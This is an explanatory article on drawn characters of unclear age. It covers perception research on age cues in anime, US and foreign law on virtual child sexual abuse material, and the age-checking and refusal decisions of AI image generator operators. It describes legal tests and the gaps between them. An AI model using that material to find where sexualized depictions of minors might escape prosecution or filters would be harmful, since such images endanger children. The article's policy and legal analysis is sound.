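# Drawn characters of unclear age: the law, the limits of age estimation, and rules for AI image generators

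## Why a drawn character's age can be unclear, and what a generator has to decide

Stylized art is art that looks visibly different from a photograph, such as anime, manga, cartoons and caricature. Artists in these styles often give adult characters large eyes, small chins and slight builds. Viewers take those features as signs of youth in real people, so they can disagree about whether a drawing shows a teenager or a grown woman. A character is age-ambiguous if reasonable viewers could take it for either a minor or an adult. A minor here means a person under 18, or a character presented as one, unless a particular law sets another age. Companies that run AI image generators constantly have to deal with age-ambiguous characters, because their generators must refuse sexual images of minors but still produce the ordinary pictures that make up most of these styles.

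A text-to-image system is a neural network trained on a very large number of captioned pictures to link words to visual patterns. When a user types a request, called a prompt, most of these systems start with random noise and remove it in small steps, guiding each step toward a picture that fits the words. If the prompt doesn't specify an age, nothing else in this process sets one, so the same prompt can produce a figure who looks sixteen on one run and twenty-five on the next.

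### The cues, and what a drawing does to them

People judge age from different features at different stages of life. From birth to adulthood, the shape of the face changes most, because parts of the skull grow at different rates, as Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues (2026) explain in *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs*. After that, the main signs of age are in the skin, such as wrinkles, eye bags and age spots. At 18, growth is nearly over and the skin has hardly begun to age visibly. In the Chinese women measured for *Facial Skin Aging Stages in Chinese Females*, crow's feet appeared at around 23, and the fine lines around the eyes increased significantly only after 42. So skin can't distinguish a woman of 19 from a girl of 17, even in a good photograph. It can show that a woman of 40 is not a child, but a drawing with flat, even skin leaves out that information.

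Kim, Muqeet and colleagues (2024) describe this loss in *ToonAging*, which presents software for changing the age of cartoon portraits. They first used one network to make a photographed face older or younger and another to turn the result into a drawing. The second network removed the wrinkles, and the drawing no longer had a discernible age. Their own method, which does both in one step, kept the signs of age. The style and the tools therefore tend to remove these signs but don't have to, and an artist who wants a character to look fifty can still draw the wrinkles.

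High facial contrast may also make drawn characters look younger. Porcheron, Mauger and Russell (2013), in *Aspects of Facial Contrast Decrease with Age*, found that real women's faces looked younger when the researchers increased the contrast between the features and the surrounding skin. A typical anime face has high contrast, with dark, heavy lashes and bright irises on nearly blank skin. The study didn't test drawings, so applying its finding to anime is a guess, though a reasonable one.

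Stylized drawings keep more of a face's shape than of its skin detail, but artists change the shape too. Young children have larger and rounder eyes relative to the face than adults, features that sit lower on the face, small noses with a sunken bridge, and big heads for their bodies. *Designing Animated Characters for Children of Different Ages* (Carter, Mahler and colleagues, 2016) collects the research on these differences. Cartoonists exaggerate several of these features in characters of every age. *A deep look into animated eyes* (Rozema, Zakaria and Ní Dhubhghaill, 2022) measured 100 animated characters and found that most had eyes two to three times the normal human size and nearly all had oversized heads. The article is a humorous piece by eye specialists, who call their own analysis cursory, but it gives a useful rough size for the effect. No human of any age has eyes that large,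 so a viewer has to compare such a face with others in the same style rather than with real faces.

Anime artists do draw older characters differently. In *The assessment of the biological age of children`s characters*, Bisiecka and Borysławski (2022) measured 173 faces from 90 popular anime series, all of characters between 10 and 18 whose ages were given by their creators or the plots. They divided each measurement by the distance between the pupils so that they could compare large and small drawings. In both boys and girls, eye height tended to decrease with age and the lower face tended to lengthen. However, these differences are of limited use for working out a character's age from a drawing.

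A drawn character's age is hard to judge partly because typical proportions vary between productions. Carter and her colleagues at Disney Research measured the main characters of 19 animated films and shows and compared their proportions with the recommended age of the viewers. The younger the audience, the larger the head relative to the body (a correlation of −0.72, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation) and the larger the eyes relative to the head (−0.67). Big eyes may therefore indicate a young character or only a show for small children. The analysis did not account for the characters' own ages, and shows for preschoolers presumably have younger heroes, so it cannot fully separate the two explanations.

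Body proportions raise the same problem more starkly. Artists measure a figure in heads, and an average adult is about seven and a half heads tall. In the photographs used for the experiments in *The Relative Contribution of Facial and Body Information* (Hwang, Lee and Kim, 2024), the adult women were about 7.7 heads tall and the children, who looked two or three years old, were about 4.4. Viewers rely on this ratio even in figures that are barely human. In older studies reviewed in the paper, people gave higher ages to line drawings of robots, aliens and flower people as the head became smaller relative to the body. In chibi, a comic anime style with huge heads and stubby limbs, a figure may be only two or three heads tall. An adult drawn this way has a larger head for her height than a real toddler. Because the artist gives adults and children the same proportions, viewers can learn almost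 nothing about a character's age from the ratio.

Many anime characters also combine a childlike face with a mature body. Hwang and her colleagues tested similar combinations by swapping children's and adults' heads and asking 30 students to rate the results for cuteness on a six-point scale. A child's face raised the average rating by about 1.6 points over an adult's, and a child's body raised it by about 0.6. This is indirect evidence at best, because the students rated cuteness and not age, but it suggests that a mature body will not always outweigh a young face.

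### Why drawn women look younger than drawn men

Real faces partly explain why a drawn character's age can be unclear. Puberty changes male faces more than female ones, and an adult woman's face keeps more of a child's features. Bisiecka and Borysławski give this as the reason they had more difficulty with female characters. In their data, square chins appeared on none of the boys aged 10 to 12, on 2 of the 31 aged 13 to 15, and on 7 of the 31 aged 16 to 18. A square chin is therefore decent evidence that a male character is in his late teens or older, though its absence shows little, since most of the oldest boys didn't have one either. Drawn women mostly lack this cue, as the researchers found no age-related difference in chin shape among the girls.

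Ideas of beauty also make a drawn character's age less clear. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz used the term "baby schema" for the features that make infants appealing, such as a large head, large low-set eyes and round cheeks. Researchers now mostly treat the schema as a matter of degree, according to *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* (Kawaguchi and Waller, 2024), so an adult face can also score high on it. Earlier research cited in *The impact of baby schema on perceived attractiveness, beauty, and cuteness* found that attractive women's faces combine infant-like features with mature ones. An artist who draws a beautiful woman in an exaggerated style is likely to enlarge her infant-like features.

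The exaggeration can be large. In a comparison reported by Slate (2013), the sociologist Philip Cohen compared Disney couples with body measurements of American soldiers. Men's wrists in the films were often three or four times as large as women's, while the real average ratio is about 1.15 to 1. The heroine of *Frozen* has eyes bigger than her wrists. Rozema and his co-authors also found that female characters tended to have pupils twice the size of male characters' pupils. In Japanese manga and anime, the attractive young female character type that spread from the early 1980s has large eyes, a small chin and a compact face by convention, whatever age the story gives her.

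A rule that counted large eyes and small chins as proof of childhood would therefore reject drawings of adult women far more often than drawings of adult men. It would also score features one at a time, which is not how people see faces. Kawaguchi and Waller point out that eye size alone correlates poorly even with cuteness, because viewers take in the features together.

### Apparent age, stated age and the missing true age

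Apparent age is the age a viewer would give a person or character from the picture alone. For a real person, researchers can compare it with their actual age. Ganel and his colleagues give the example of a 34-year-old man whom observers judge to be 37 on average, an error of three years. They distinguish this error from the spread of individual guesses around their average. Guesses about drawings also vary, and for an age-ambiguous character they fall on both sides of 18.

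A drawn character has no real date of birth, and there is nobody to examine, just as there was never a real Sherlock Holmes, the example used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictional Entities*. Fictional characters are also incomplete. Voltolini, in *A Suitable Metaphysics for Fictional Entities*, says any good theory of them must respect this, as well as the fact that they really have the properties their stories give them. A real man either has blood type A or does not, whether or not anyone checks, but if no story gives Holmes a blood type, there is no answer to find. Age works the same way. If an author writes that a character is 16, she is 16 in that story. If nobody writes anything about her age, she has no exact age for even a good estimator to discover.

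A character's stated age is the age that a prompt, caption, story or author gives, and these sources can disagree. The author of a manga may have made a character 15, while a user who asks for a picture of her may type that she is 25. The resulting picture may look like a girl of 12 or a woman of 30. The age in the source work should be considered separately because it existed before the request and an auditor can look it up, whereas a user can type any number. In some stories, a character is several hundred years old but has a child's body. National laws differ on whether the character's appearance or the age in the story counts.

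Context can help when a character's body doesn't make their age clear. Bisiecka and Borysławski mention Japanese school uniforms, which point to a stage of schooling, and speech habits, such as the word a male character uses for "I". They also suggest identifying the original behind a piece of fan art and checking what its author wrote. These clues don't measure age. A character may be wearing a uniform as a costume, and an original character just invented in a prompt has no source to check.

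People who label drawn characters for AI research need a way to handle unclear ages. *PixelSmile* (2026), a paper on editing facial expressions, includes the instructions for an automatic labeler of anime images. The labeler had to describe only visible facts, without inferring identity or story, and choose an age group from a list that ran from "child" to "senior" and also included "unknown". This is sensible for a dataset, because it records a character's apparent age only when there is one. It would be little help to a safety system, because "teen" runs from 13 to 19 and so includes both minors and adults. A generator that gets the answer "unknown" also still has to either produce the picture or refuse.

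### Three kinds of image

How much a character's age matters depends on the kind of picture. Some images, including photographs and edited photographs, show real children. Sexual images of real children are child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The child shown has a true age, even if investigators never learn it.

Photorealistic images are generated or edited images that a viewer could take for a photograph. They may show a real child's face or an invented one, and a viewer often can't tell which. Viewers can tell that plainly drawn images aren't photographs, and most of these images show characters who aren't based on real people. Sexual depictions of minors made without any real or identifiable child are virtual CSAM, whether they are photorealistic or drawn.

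An operator cannot always tell from appearance alone whether a drawing depicts a real child, so the image's origin also matters. For example, a parent can upload a holiday photograph and ask for an anime version of the family. The result is clearly a drawing, but it still depicts those particular children.

### Two questions and two ways to be wrong

The operator of a generator has to decide whether each request or finished image is sexual and whether the character appears to be a minor. The central problem arises only when both are true. A comic about a school sports day or a birthday card for a six-year-old can show characters who are obviously children, because neither is sexual. For the same reason, an elf of unclear age in a fantasy landscape can stay ambiguous. A sexual image of a character who is clearly an adult falls under the operator's general policy on adult material, which some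 operators forbid altogether.

The order of the questions matters in practice. An operator who first screens for youthful looks will probably flag a large share of all anime, most of it harmless. If the operator starts with a sexual-content check, the age question arises only for material found to be sexual. In this check, software or a human reviewer decides whether a request or image is sexual, whatever the age of those shown. Some cases are difficult, since a medical diagram or a life-drawing study can show nudity without being sexual, but the check doesn't require guessing the age of a drawn character, who has no actual age.

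Either check can produce a missed case, where it lets through a request or image that the written rule forbids, or a wrongful refusal, where it blocks one that the rule allows. An operator without a written rule can't count these errors, because reviewers who disagree about a picture have no standard for deciding who is right.

Missed cases and wrongful refusals harm different people. If a missed case involves a real child's likeness, that child is harmed most. Where no real child appears, the possible harms are less direct and the evidence about them is more disputed, but the operator and the user may still face legal consequences. Wrongful refusals waste the time of artists, publishers and ordinary users, who sometimes lose work as well. They most affect people who draw adult women in styles that make them look young, and anyone whose adult characters are short or slight.

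Operators are also more likely to hear about wrongful refusals than missed cases. An illustrator whose harmless picture is replaced by a warning knows at once that something went wrong and can complain. A user who asked for a picture that should have been refused, and got it, has no reason to report it. An operator therefore can't judge a system by complaints alone and has to search for missed cases.

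## What United States law says when no real child is depicted

Sexual images of real children are illegal throughout the United States, regardless of artistic merit. If an image shows no real child, its legality depends mainly on whether it is obscene, and partly on whether the accused person made it, sent it to someone or only kept it at home. The Supreme Court developed these rules between 1969 and 2002, in cases about film reels, photographs and early computer graphics. In August 2026, a federal appeals court applied them to images from an AI generator. Lee (2026) wrote the court's opinion, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, and reviewed most of the earlier cases in it.

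### Obscenity and the exception for the home

The First Amendment prevents the government from restricting speech, and courts count pictures as speech. Obscenity is one of the exceptions. Under the test from Miller v. California (1973), a work is obscene only if a prosecutor shows three things. First, the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest, roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex. Second, the work depicts, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that the law specifically defines. Third, the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

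Juries use their community's standards to judge prurience and offensiveness, but not artistic value. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear a case about cartoons, traces that distinction to a 1977 ruling. It also points out that courts can overturn a jury's finding of obscenity. In Jenkins v. Georgia (1974), the Supreme Court threw out a conviction for showing the Hollywood film *Carnal Knowledge* because the film was not obscene.

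In Stanley v. Georgia (1969), four years before Miller, the Court held that a state can't punish people merely for keeping obscene material in their own homes. Police had found three reels of obscene film in a man's house, and Georgia had convicted him of possessing them. The state argued that it could protect his mind from the effects of obscenity, but the Court rejected this argument.

The right is narrow. In several later cases, the Court refused to extend it to selling obscene material, carrying it across state lines, or even importing it for private use. A person may therefore have a right to keep an obscene film at home without anyone else having a right to supply it.

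### Why real children changed the rule

New York v. Ferber (1982) concerned a man who sold two films of real children to an undercover police officer. New York's highest court struck down the law he was convicted under because it also covered material that wasn't obscene. The Supreme Court reversed, treating sexual images of children as a separate category that the First Amendment doesn't protect, even when the images aren't obscene.

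The justices' main concern was harm to children. A film is a permanent record of the abuse, and each new viewer adds to the harm. Sales also give people a financial motive to abuse more children. The justices thought that such images had very little value. They also considered Miller's criteria of offensiveness and artistic merit irrelevant, since a film's artistic merit does not lessen the harm to a child abused in making it.

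The Court relied on the same reasoning in Osborne v. Ohio (1990), when it allowed states to punish people for keeping such images at home. Ohio wanted to protect children by destroying the market for the images, whereas Georgia had tried to control what Stanley thought. Punishing buyers was a reasonable way to reduce demand. The justices also mentioned evidence that abusers show the images to other children to persuade them to take part.

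These reasons are strong when a real child is involved, but it isn't obvious that they apply to a picture made without one.

### The ban that failed in 2002

In 1996 Congress passed the Child Pornography Prevention Act, which extended the federal ban on child pornography to any picture, including a computer-generated one, that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" in sexually explicit conduct. The picture didn't have to be obscene. A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry sued, and the Supreme Court struck the provision down in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002).

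Because the law did not incorporate the Miller test, the government could not defend it as a ban on obscenity and had to rely on Ferber. The Court replied that Ferber was about how a work was produced, and nobody had abused a child to produce these pictures. The Court was also worried about the law's effect on serious art, since writers and filmmakers have long dealt with teenage sexuality. Its examples included *Romeo and Juliet* and *American Beauty*.

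The government offered four further arguments, and the Court rejected each of them:

- **Abusers could use virtual images to seduce children.** The Court answered that the government can't ban speech that is fit for adults just because it might reach a child. Abusers can misuse cartoons, video games and candy too.
- **The images could encourage abusers to act.** A mere tendency to encourage crime isn't a sufficient reason to ban speech, and the government had shown only a "remote connection" between the images and actual abuse.
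- **Banning virtual images would help to eliminate the market for real ones.** The Court found this implausible. If buyers really accepted either kind, producers would switch to the virtual kind, since few would risk prison by abusing a child when a computer image would do.
- **Prosecutors could not prove that an image was real if virtual ones looked the same.** The Court held that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech.

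New evidence could in theory change the replies about encouragement and the market, because they depend partly on facts. On encouragement, the Court itself left room for the government to show a much stronger and more direct link to abuse. The replies about seduction and proof are matters of principle, and better technology doesn't obviously weaken them.

The ruling also didn't cover "morphed" pictures, in which someone alters an innocent photograph of a real child to make it sexual. Congress had banned these in a separate provision that the trade association hadn't challenged, and the Court remarked that such pictures affect real children and so are closer to those in Ferber. According to a memo from the North Dakota Legislature, courts have since consistently read federal law as prohibiting sexually explicit images of an identifiable minor, even if the images were altered. An operator therefore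 can't rely on the 2002 ruling when a user uploads a photograph of a real child and asks for an anime version.

### The statute that names drawings and cartoons

Congress responded in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which treats realistic images and drawings differently. It replaced "appears to be" with a narrower definition covering computer images that are "indistinguishable" from a real minor. The definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. For realistic images, the Act also let defendants escape conviction by showing that no actual minor was involved. In a report that Hall and Carpenter quote, the Senate committee behind the bill described wholly virtual images as too slow and expensive to make, and it didn't expect them to be common for some time, but today anyone with a decent home computer can make them.

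Drawings come under another part of the Act, section 1466A of title 18 of the United States Code. It covers "a visual depiction of any kind, including a drawing, cartoon, sculpture, or painting". Subsection (a) applies to people who knowingly produce, distribute or receive such material, or possess it with intent to distribute, and a first offense carries five to twenty years in prison. Subsection (b) applies to simple possession. The case must have some link to interstate or foreign commerce, which using a computer or the internet usually provides. Under subsection (c), the minor depicted need not actually exist.

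Each of these offenses has two branches. Under the obscenity branch, the prosecutor must prove that the picture depicts a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct and that it is obscene under every part of the Miller test.

The "appears to be" branch covers a shorter list of more extreme conduct. The image must be, or appear to be, of a minor, and it must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Lack of serious value is the only one of Miller's three conditions that applies, so the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the image is prurient or patently offensive by community standards. The branch reuses wording that the Supreme Court struck down in 2002, but for a smaller range of images and with an exception for serious work.

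Courts have upheld the obscenity branch. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), the Fourth Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts, upheld convictions for receiving obscene anime cartoons and held that no real child was necessary. It added that *Stanley* doesn't prevent the government from controlling the channels through which obscene material travels. In *United States v. Buie* (2019), the Eighth Circuit rejected a challenge to the possession offense as a whole because it covers only obscene pictures. The Fifth Circuit agreed in *United States v. Arthur* (2022) that the minor need not exist. The Eighth Circuit relied on both *Buie* and *Arthur* in *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025).

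The "appears to be" branch is more open to constitutional challenge. United States v. Handley (2008) involved an Iowa collector who had ordered manga from Japan. The district judge held that this branch was unconstitutional because it omitted two of Miller's conditions and so covered speech that the First Amendment protects. Handley later pleaded guilty under the obscenity branch, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. In United States v. Dean (2011), however, the Eleventh Circuit rejected a similar challenge because the defendant hadn't shown that the branch covered a substantial amount of protected speech. One district judge's ruling is therefore not enough for a company to assume that the branch is unenforceable.

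### Seaton and the age of a cartoon

The clearest recent test of the law on drawings began in Arkansas, where investigators found three anime images and a cache of deleted images of real children on Eddie Seaton's computer. In May 2023 a jury convicted him of receiving obscene representations of child sexual abuse, based on the anime images, and of possessing CSAM, based on the deleted ones. The judge sentenced him to 84 months in prison for the two convictions together, so the sentence isn't a good guide to what someone would receive for cartoons alone.

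On appeal, Seaton argued that the statute was unconstitutional in his case because the anime images showed no real children. The Eighth Circuit disagreed in October 2025, holding that the First Amendment doesn't protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional. Free Speech Coalition didn't help him, because the law in that case didn't require the images to be obscene. The court also found that a reasonable jury could have considered the three images obscene. The opinion is unpublished, which limits its force as precedent, but the same court's published decision in Buie rests on the same point about obscenity.

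In their petition to the Supreme Court, dated March 5, 2026, Hall and Carpenter called it "irrational" to assign an age to a cartoon, an issue the Eighth Circuit had barely addressed. They asked how anyone can tell a character's age if the artist gives no context, since the character may be an adult who looks young or may not be human at all. They added that the statute protects a "minor", which federal law defines as a person under eighteen, and that a cartoon isn't a person.

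The argument about age is a good one when a character's age is unclear from the drawing and its author never gave one. But the lawyers applied it too broadly, to every cartoon. People can recognize a drawing of a young child as easily as a drawing of a horse, even though neither the child nor the horse exists.

The petition's argument about the word "person" is weaker still, since the statute lists cartoons and doesn't require the minor to exist. The petition suggests that Congress only wanted to spare prosecutors from proving a real victim's name and date of birth, but that is hard to reconcile with a list that also includes sculptures and paintings. It also places the words "appears to be" in the obscenity branch, when they are in the other branch.

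Hall and Carpenter's argument about uncertainty is stronger. They argued that most people will find any sexual picture of a child offensive, so the obscenity requirement may protect defendants very little in practice. Artists and sellers can't easily predict what a jury will decide. Miller's exception for serious value offers some protection, but an artist may have to go through a trial to benefit from it.

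The Supreme Court declined to hear Seaton's case. The Solicitor General's *Waiver* (2026), dated March 27, gave up the government's right to respond to the petition, No. 25-7088. The Court's *Order List* (2026) for April 20 includes the petition among dozens that the justices refused without comment. Such a refusal doesn't mean that the justices agree with the lower court, but it left Seaton's conviction in place.

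The Eighth Circuit treated the characters as boys and gave no method for deciding the age of a drawn character. If a character's age were unclear, a jury would presumably have to judge it from the picture and whatever context the lawyers could supply. That context might include a stated age of 25 or 900, but neither the statute nor the Eighth Circuit's opinion makes a stated age a defense.

### Anderegg and images kept at home

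Steven Anderegg's case in Wisconsin was the first criminal case about generative AI and virtual CSAM to reach a federal appeals court, as far as Pfefferkorn knew when writing *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* (2025). Prosecutors allege that he used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to produce photorealistic obscene images of minors, and sent some to a boy on Instagram. They charged him under the obscenity branch of section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and under another law with transferring obscene material to a minor. They conceded that the images don't show any real child.

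In February 2025 the district judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. The government appealed, and on August 25, 2026 the Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal.

The government first argued that Stanley didn't apply because the case involved interstate commerce. Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines, and he had downloaded the software from the internet. The judges replied that the film reels in Stanley had almost certainly crossed state lines too. If this link were enough, Stanley would cover hardly anything in a modern home, and the district judge had warned that it would become "a dead letter". The government also argued that Stanley protects only obscene material about adults. The judges found that Stanley had depended on where the material was, not on what it showed.

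The government then argued that virtual CSAM deserves the same exception as real CSAM under Osborne. It repeated the arguments about seduction, encouragement, the market and the difficulty of proof. The full opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), quotes the government's 2001 and 2025 briefs for comparison, and their claims about seduction are almost the same. In 2002 the Supreme Court had invited stronger evidence that virtual images lead to abuse, but the government didn't provide any. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

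The factual case for the argument about proof has clearly become stronger, because generated photographs can now fool people and investigators may spend time looking for children who don't exist. But the Supreme Court had rejected that argument on principle, and a lower court has to follow the Supreme Court even when its judge has doubts, as Judge Lee admitted to having.

The decision concerns only one person's possession of images in his own home, and it binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. It doesn't directly conflict with Buie, where the defendant challenged the possession offense as a whole, because Anderegg challenged only its use against him. Anderegg's images were photorealistic, but the court's reasons would cover drawings at least as well, since a cartoon is easy to tell from a photograph of a real child.

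Pfefferkorn points out that the district judge also refused to extend Stanley from possession to production, even for someone who generates obscene images with a model on a private computer. A person in Wisconsin may therefore have a constitutional right to keep an obscene image but can still go to prison for making it.

### Whether the Supreme Court will reconsider

Two of the three Seventh Circuit judges wanted more guidance. In a separate opinion joined by Judge Kolar, Judge Lee recalled that some Supreme Court justices had foreseen the problem in 2002. Justice O'Connor had warned that new technology would make it nearly impossible to enforce the laws against real CSAM. Justice Thomas had written that the government might then have a compelling interest in regulating a narrow category of otherwise lawful speech. Lee added that, according to some experts, that day may have arrived.

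Lee also raised an argument that the government hadn't made. Researchers have found hundreds of images of real abuse in a major dataset used to train image generators. If developers or users want such images for training, a market for virtual CSAM could increase demand for real CSAM. In 2002 the Court had assumed that virtual images would replace real ones. Lee's argument seems to be the most promising way to revive Osborne's reasoning, because it connects a generated picture to actual children. It would need evidence about how people build these models, and Lee acknowledged that the record in Anderegg didn't contain enough of it.

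Two commentators at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, have since called for another look at the law. Lyons (2026) writes in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the large-scale arrival of AI-made material warrants reconsidering the reasons for the 2002 decision. In November, Calvert (2026) argued in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that Anderegg shows the need for the Supreme Court to clarify the law. No rehearing or further appeal had been reported by early December 2026. The government's usual 90 days to petition the Supreme Court ended on November 23, although a justice can extend that period.

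Even if the Court reconsiders, the law on drawings may not change much. The best arguments for a new rule are that generated images look real and overwhelm investigators, and neither applies to an obvious cartoon. Hall and Carpenter relied on this difference when they conceded that the government may have an interest in prosecuting realistic AI images. The argument about training data does apply to cartoons, since a model trained on images of real abuse could also produce anime.

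### State laws

Some state criminal laws now mention AI images or cartoons. Texas has one of the broadest. Its Senate Bill 20, in force since September 1, 2025, makes it a felony to possess, view or promote obscene material that appears to depict a child under 18. The offense applies whether the image shows an actual child, is a cartoon or animation, or comes from AI software.

The Texas law uses the "appears to be" wording but also requires the material to be obscene, so it avoids the main defect of the 1996 federal law. The wording makes it easier to prosecute a case involving a character of unclear age, because the jury can consider how old the character looks without settling the character's actual age.

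However, the law also covers people who only keep such material at home. WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) described Anderegg as creating a potential constitutional test for it. Texas is outside the Seventh Circuit, so its courts don't have to follow Anderegg, but they do have to follow Stanley. A defendant charged with private possession could therefore make the same argument as Anderegg, but one charged with promoting the material could not. Texas law defines "promote" broadly to include manufacturing, transmitting and publishing.

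California changed its law with Assembly Bill 1831. The bill's supporters said the state should also prohibit obscene, artificially created images of child sexual abuse, according to a student article from the Moritz College of Law (2025). The article contrasts California with Ohio, which had no such law in October 2025. Ohio had recently updated its rules on nonconsensual sexual images, but only for images of adults. Section 1466A still applies in Ohio, as it does everywhere else in the country, so a company can't treat the state as a safe place for this material.

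### What this means for a company

Anderegg doesn't protect a company that runs an image generator, because Stanley protects a person at home, and the company makes images on its own servers and sends them to customers, often across state lines. The customer's right to keep an image doesn't help the company, because the Supreme Court has held that the right to possess obscene material doesn't include a right to have someone else supply it. Anderegg himself still faces charges of production and distribution.

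The law is less clear about when a company would be guilty of those offenses. Anderegg allegedly chose the prompts and ran the software himself. With an online service, the user writes the prompt and the company's computers make the picture, possibly without any employee seeing it. Section 1466A applies only to people who act "knowingly", and neither Seaton nor Anderegg shows how a court would apply that word to an automated service. A company that learned its system was producing such images and did nothing would be in a worse position than one that had tried to prevent them. Neither company could rely on Section 230, which shields online services from many claims over what their users post but not from federal criminal charges.

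The Miller test is a poor basis for an automatic filter meant to refuse only illegal images. Community standards differ, and a company with customers in every state can't know where a prosecutor might bring a case. A court also has to consider the work as a whole. The rest of a graphic novel may give one of its scenes serious value, but a generator usually delivers a single picture with no story. Neither software nor a reviewer with a few seconds for each image can reliably predict what a jury would decide.

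A company can avoid most of this difficulty by refusing every sexual image of a character who seems to be a minor, whether or not a court would find it obscene. It may do so because the First Amendment restricts governments, not private businesses. Such a rule will block some lawful work, including the kind of serious art that concerned the justices in 2002. The company must also decide which characters seem to be minors, with little guidance from American law. Congress wrote "depicts a minor" in one branch of section 1466A and "appears to be" in the other, without explaining how to apply either phrase to a drawn adult with a young face.

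## How other countries decide whether a drawn character counts as a child

American statutes don't specify how a jury should decide the age of a drawn character. Some other countries have settled the question more clearly, by statute or by a ruling from their highest court, but their answers differ. A sexual drawing of a child who never existed can lead to a prison sentence in South Korea or Canada, while a person in Denmark may legally keep the same drawing.

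Most of these laws take one of four approaches. Under an impression test, a court considers how old the character seems to a viewer. Under a depiction test, it considers whether the work presents the character as a person below the age limit. A realism test limits the offense to pictures that could pass for a record of real events, so it doesn't cover ordinary anime. Some countries exclude drawings from their laws on child sexual abuse material, although their obscenity laws may still apply.

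The impression and depiction tests overlap because both require a court to look at the picture. They matter most to operators whose users ask for anime, because under the other two tests the picture's style often decides the case before anyone considers the character's age.

### Impression tests in the United Kingdom and South Korea

In April 2010 the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* made it an offense in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess a "prohibited image of a child". Section 62 covers cartoons, manga, drawings and computer-generated pictures that don't look like photographs. The image has to meet three conditions:

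- **It is pornographic.** A jury must reasonably assume that its maker produced it solely or mainly for sexual arousal.
- **It is obscene.** The act also uses the words "grossly offensive" and "disgusting", but prosecutors treat these as examples of obscenity and not as easier alternatives.
- **It has a specified kind of content.** It must focus on a child's intimate parts or show one of the sexual acts listed in the act.

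Under section 65(6), the jury must treat the person shown as a child if the image conveys that impression, or if "the predominant impression conveyed" is of a child even though some physical features are not childlike. The act expressly includes imaginary children. In *Possession of prohibited images of children* (2013), Antoniou explains that the wording about physical features stops people from escaping the law by giving a child character a tail and calling it non-human. The wording also applies to the common anime combination of a childlike face and a mature body, since neither feature decides the matter alone.

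The section refers only to the impression that the image gives, not to a stated age. Typing that a character is 25 therefore doesn't change the legal position if she looks 12. The story around a picture does count toward the first condition, because the jury must consider whether a frame from a graphic novel is pornographic in the context of the series, but the act has no such rule for age.

The offense carries up to three years in prison, compared with five for possessing an indecent photograph of a child. It doesn't apply to a recording of a film that the British Board of Film Classification has passed, unless someone has extracted a scene for sexual arousal.

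Photorealistic images come under the older and stricter laws on photographs. In *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) tells prosecutors to consider whether an image would look like a photograph if printed. If so, they should prosecute it as a photograph, even if an AI system made it. In 2008, Parliament extended these laws to images derived from photographs, such as tracings and electronic conversions. A sexual anime picture made from a real child's holiday photograph can therefore fall under these laws, although it looks like a drawing.

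South Korea's law covers people and "representations" that viewers can clearly recognize as children or adolescents. In a ruling of May 30, 2019, the Supreme Court of Korea (2019) began from the fact that a drawn figure has no age of its own, only the one its creator gave it. The creator's choice shows through the features of the work. Judges should therefore decide whether an average member of society would clearly recognize the character as a minor, and they should consider the following together:

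- the character's appearance and physical development
- voice or manner of speaking
- clothing
- the situation, the background and the plot

The version of the law that applied to the case didn't include the word "clearly," which the legislature added in December 2012. The court narrowed the offense by reading the word into the earlier version. It still upheld the convictions because the characters looked under 19 and the story presented them as minors.

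A second case that year was about whether characters could count as minors because of their clothing and setting even if their bodies looked adult. The lower courts had acquitted the head of a file-sharing site on the main charge. They reasoned that the characters wore something like school uniforms but had adult-looking bodies, and that nothing in the video established who they were. In November 2019 the Supreme Court overturned the acquittal, holding that the clothing, background and situations made the characters clearly under 19 even if parts of their bodies looked mature, according to Na's *Is a Comic Depicting Sexual Acts with Characters in School Uniforms Considered 'Acheongmul'* (the last word is Korean shorthand for illegal sexual material about minors).

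British and Korean courts could therefore disagree about the same character. Suppose a character in a school manga is said to be 16 but is drawn as a woman of about 30. In Britain she may fall outside the offense, because the image doesn't give the impression of a child. A South Korean court could still find that she is a minor, based on the school setting and the plot. If a character is instead said to be 900 years old but looks 12, a British court would disregard the stated age. A Korean court would weigh it with everything else, but it would probably count for little against a child's face, body and clothes.

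Korean courts now also apply the test to deepfakes. In August 2025 the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) held that a composite made from a real minor's face is a created image, so it doesn't "feature" an actual child in the statute's sense. It can still count as a representation of one if it shows a minor in a sexual act. Judges should then also consider the real person's age and identity and how the image was made. The court upheld an acquittal on the charge of producing such material, but the defendant remained guilty under another law of making fake sexual images. A test designed for cartoons therefore decides some cases with an identifiable victim, whereas American and British law treat the images in such cases more like photographs.

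### Depiction tests in Canada and Australia

Canada's offense covers any visual representation that shows a person "who is or is depicted as being" under 18 in explicit sexual activity. The Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2025) has called this material "child sexual abuse and exploitation material" since October 10, 2025. The wording about depiction is older, and the Supreme Court of Canada interpreted it in *R. v. Sharpe* (2001).

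The court first held that the word "person" covers drawings, cartoons and computer-generated figures as well as actual people. Parliament had targeted material that creates a reasoned risk of harm to children, and the judges accepted evidence that explicit material could be harmful whether or not it showed a real child.

The court then considered whether "depicted" referred to what the maker intended, what the owner saw in the picture, or what a reasonable observer would see. It rejected the maker's intention because a picture's danger doesn't depend on it and prosecutors could almost never prove it. It also rejected the owner's view, because the same picture would then be illegal in one person's hands and legal in another's, which left the view of a reasonable observer.

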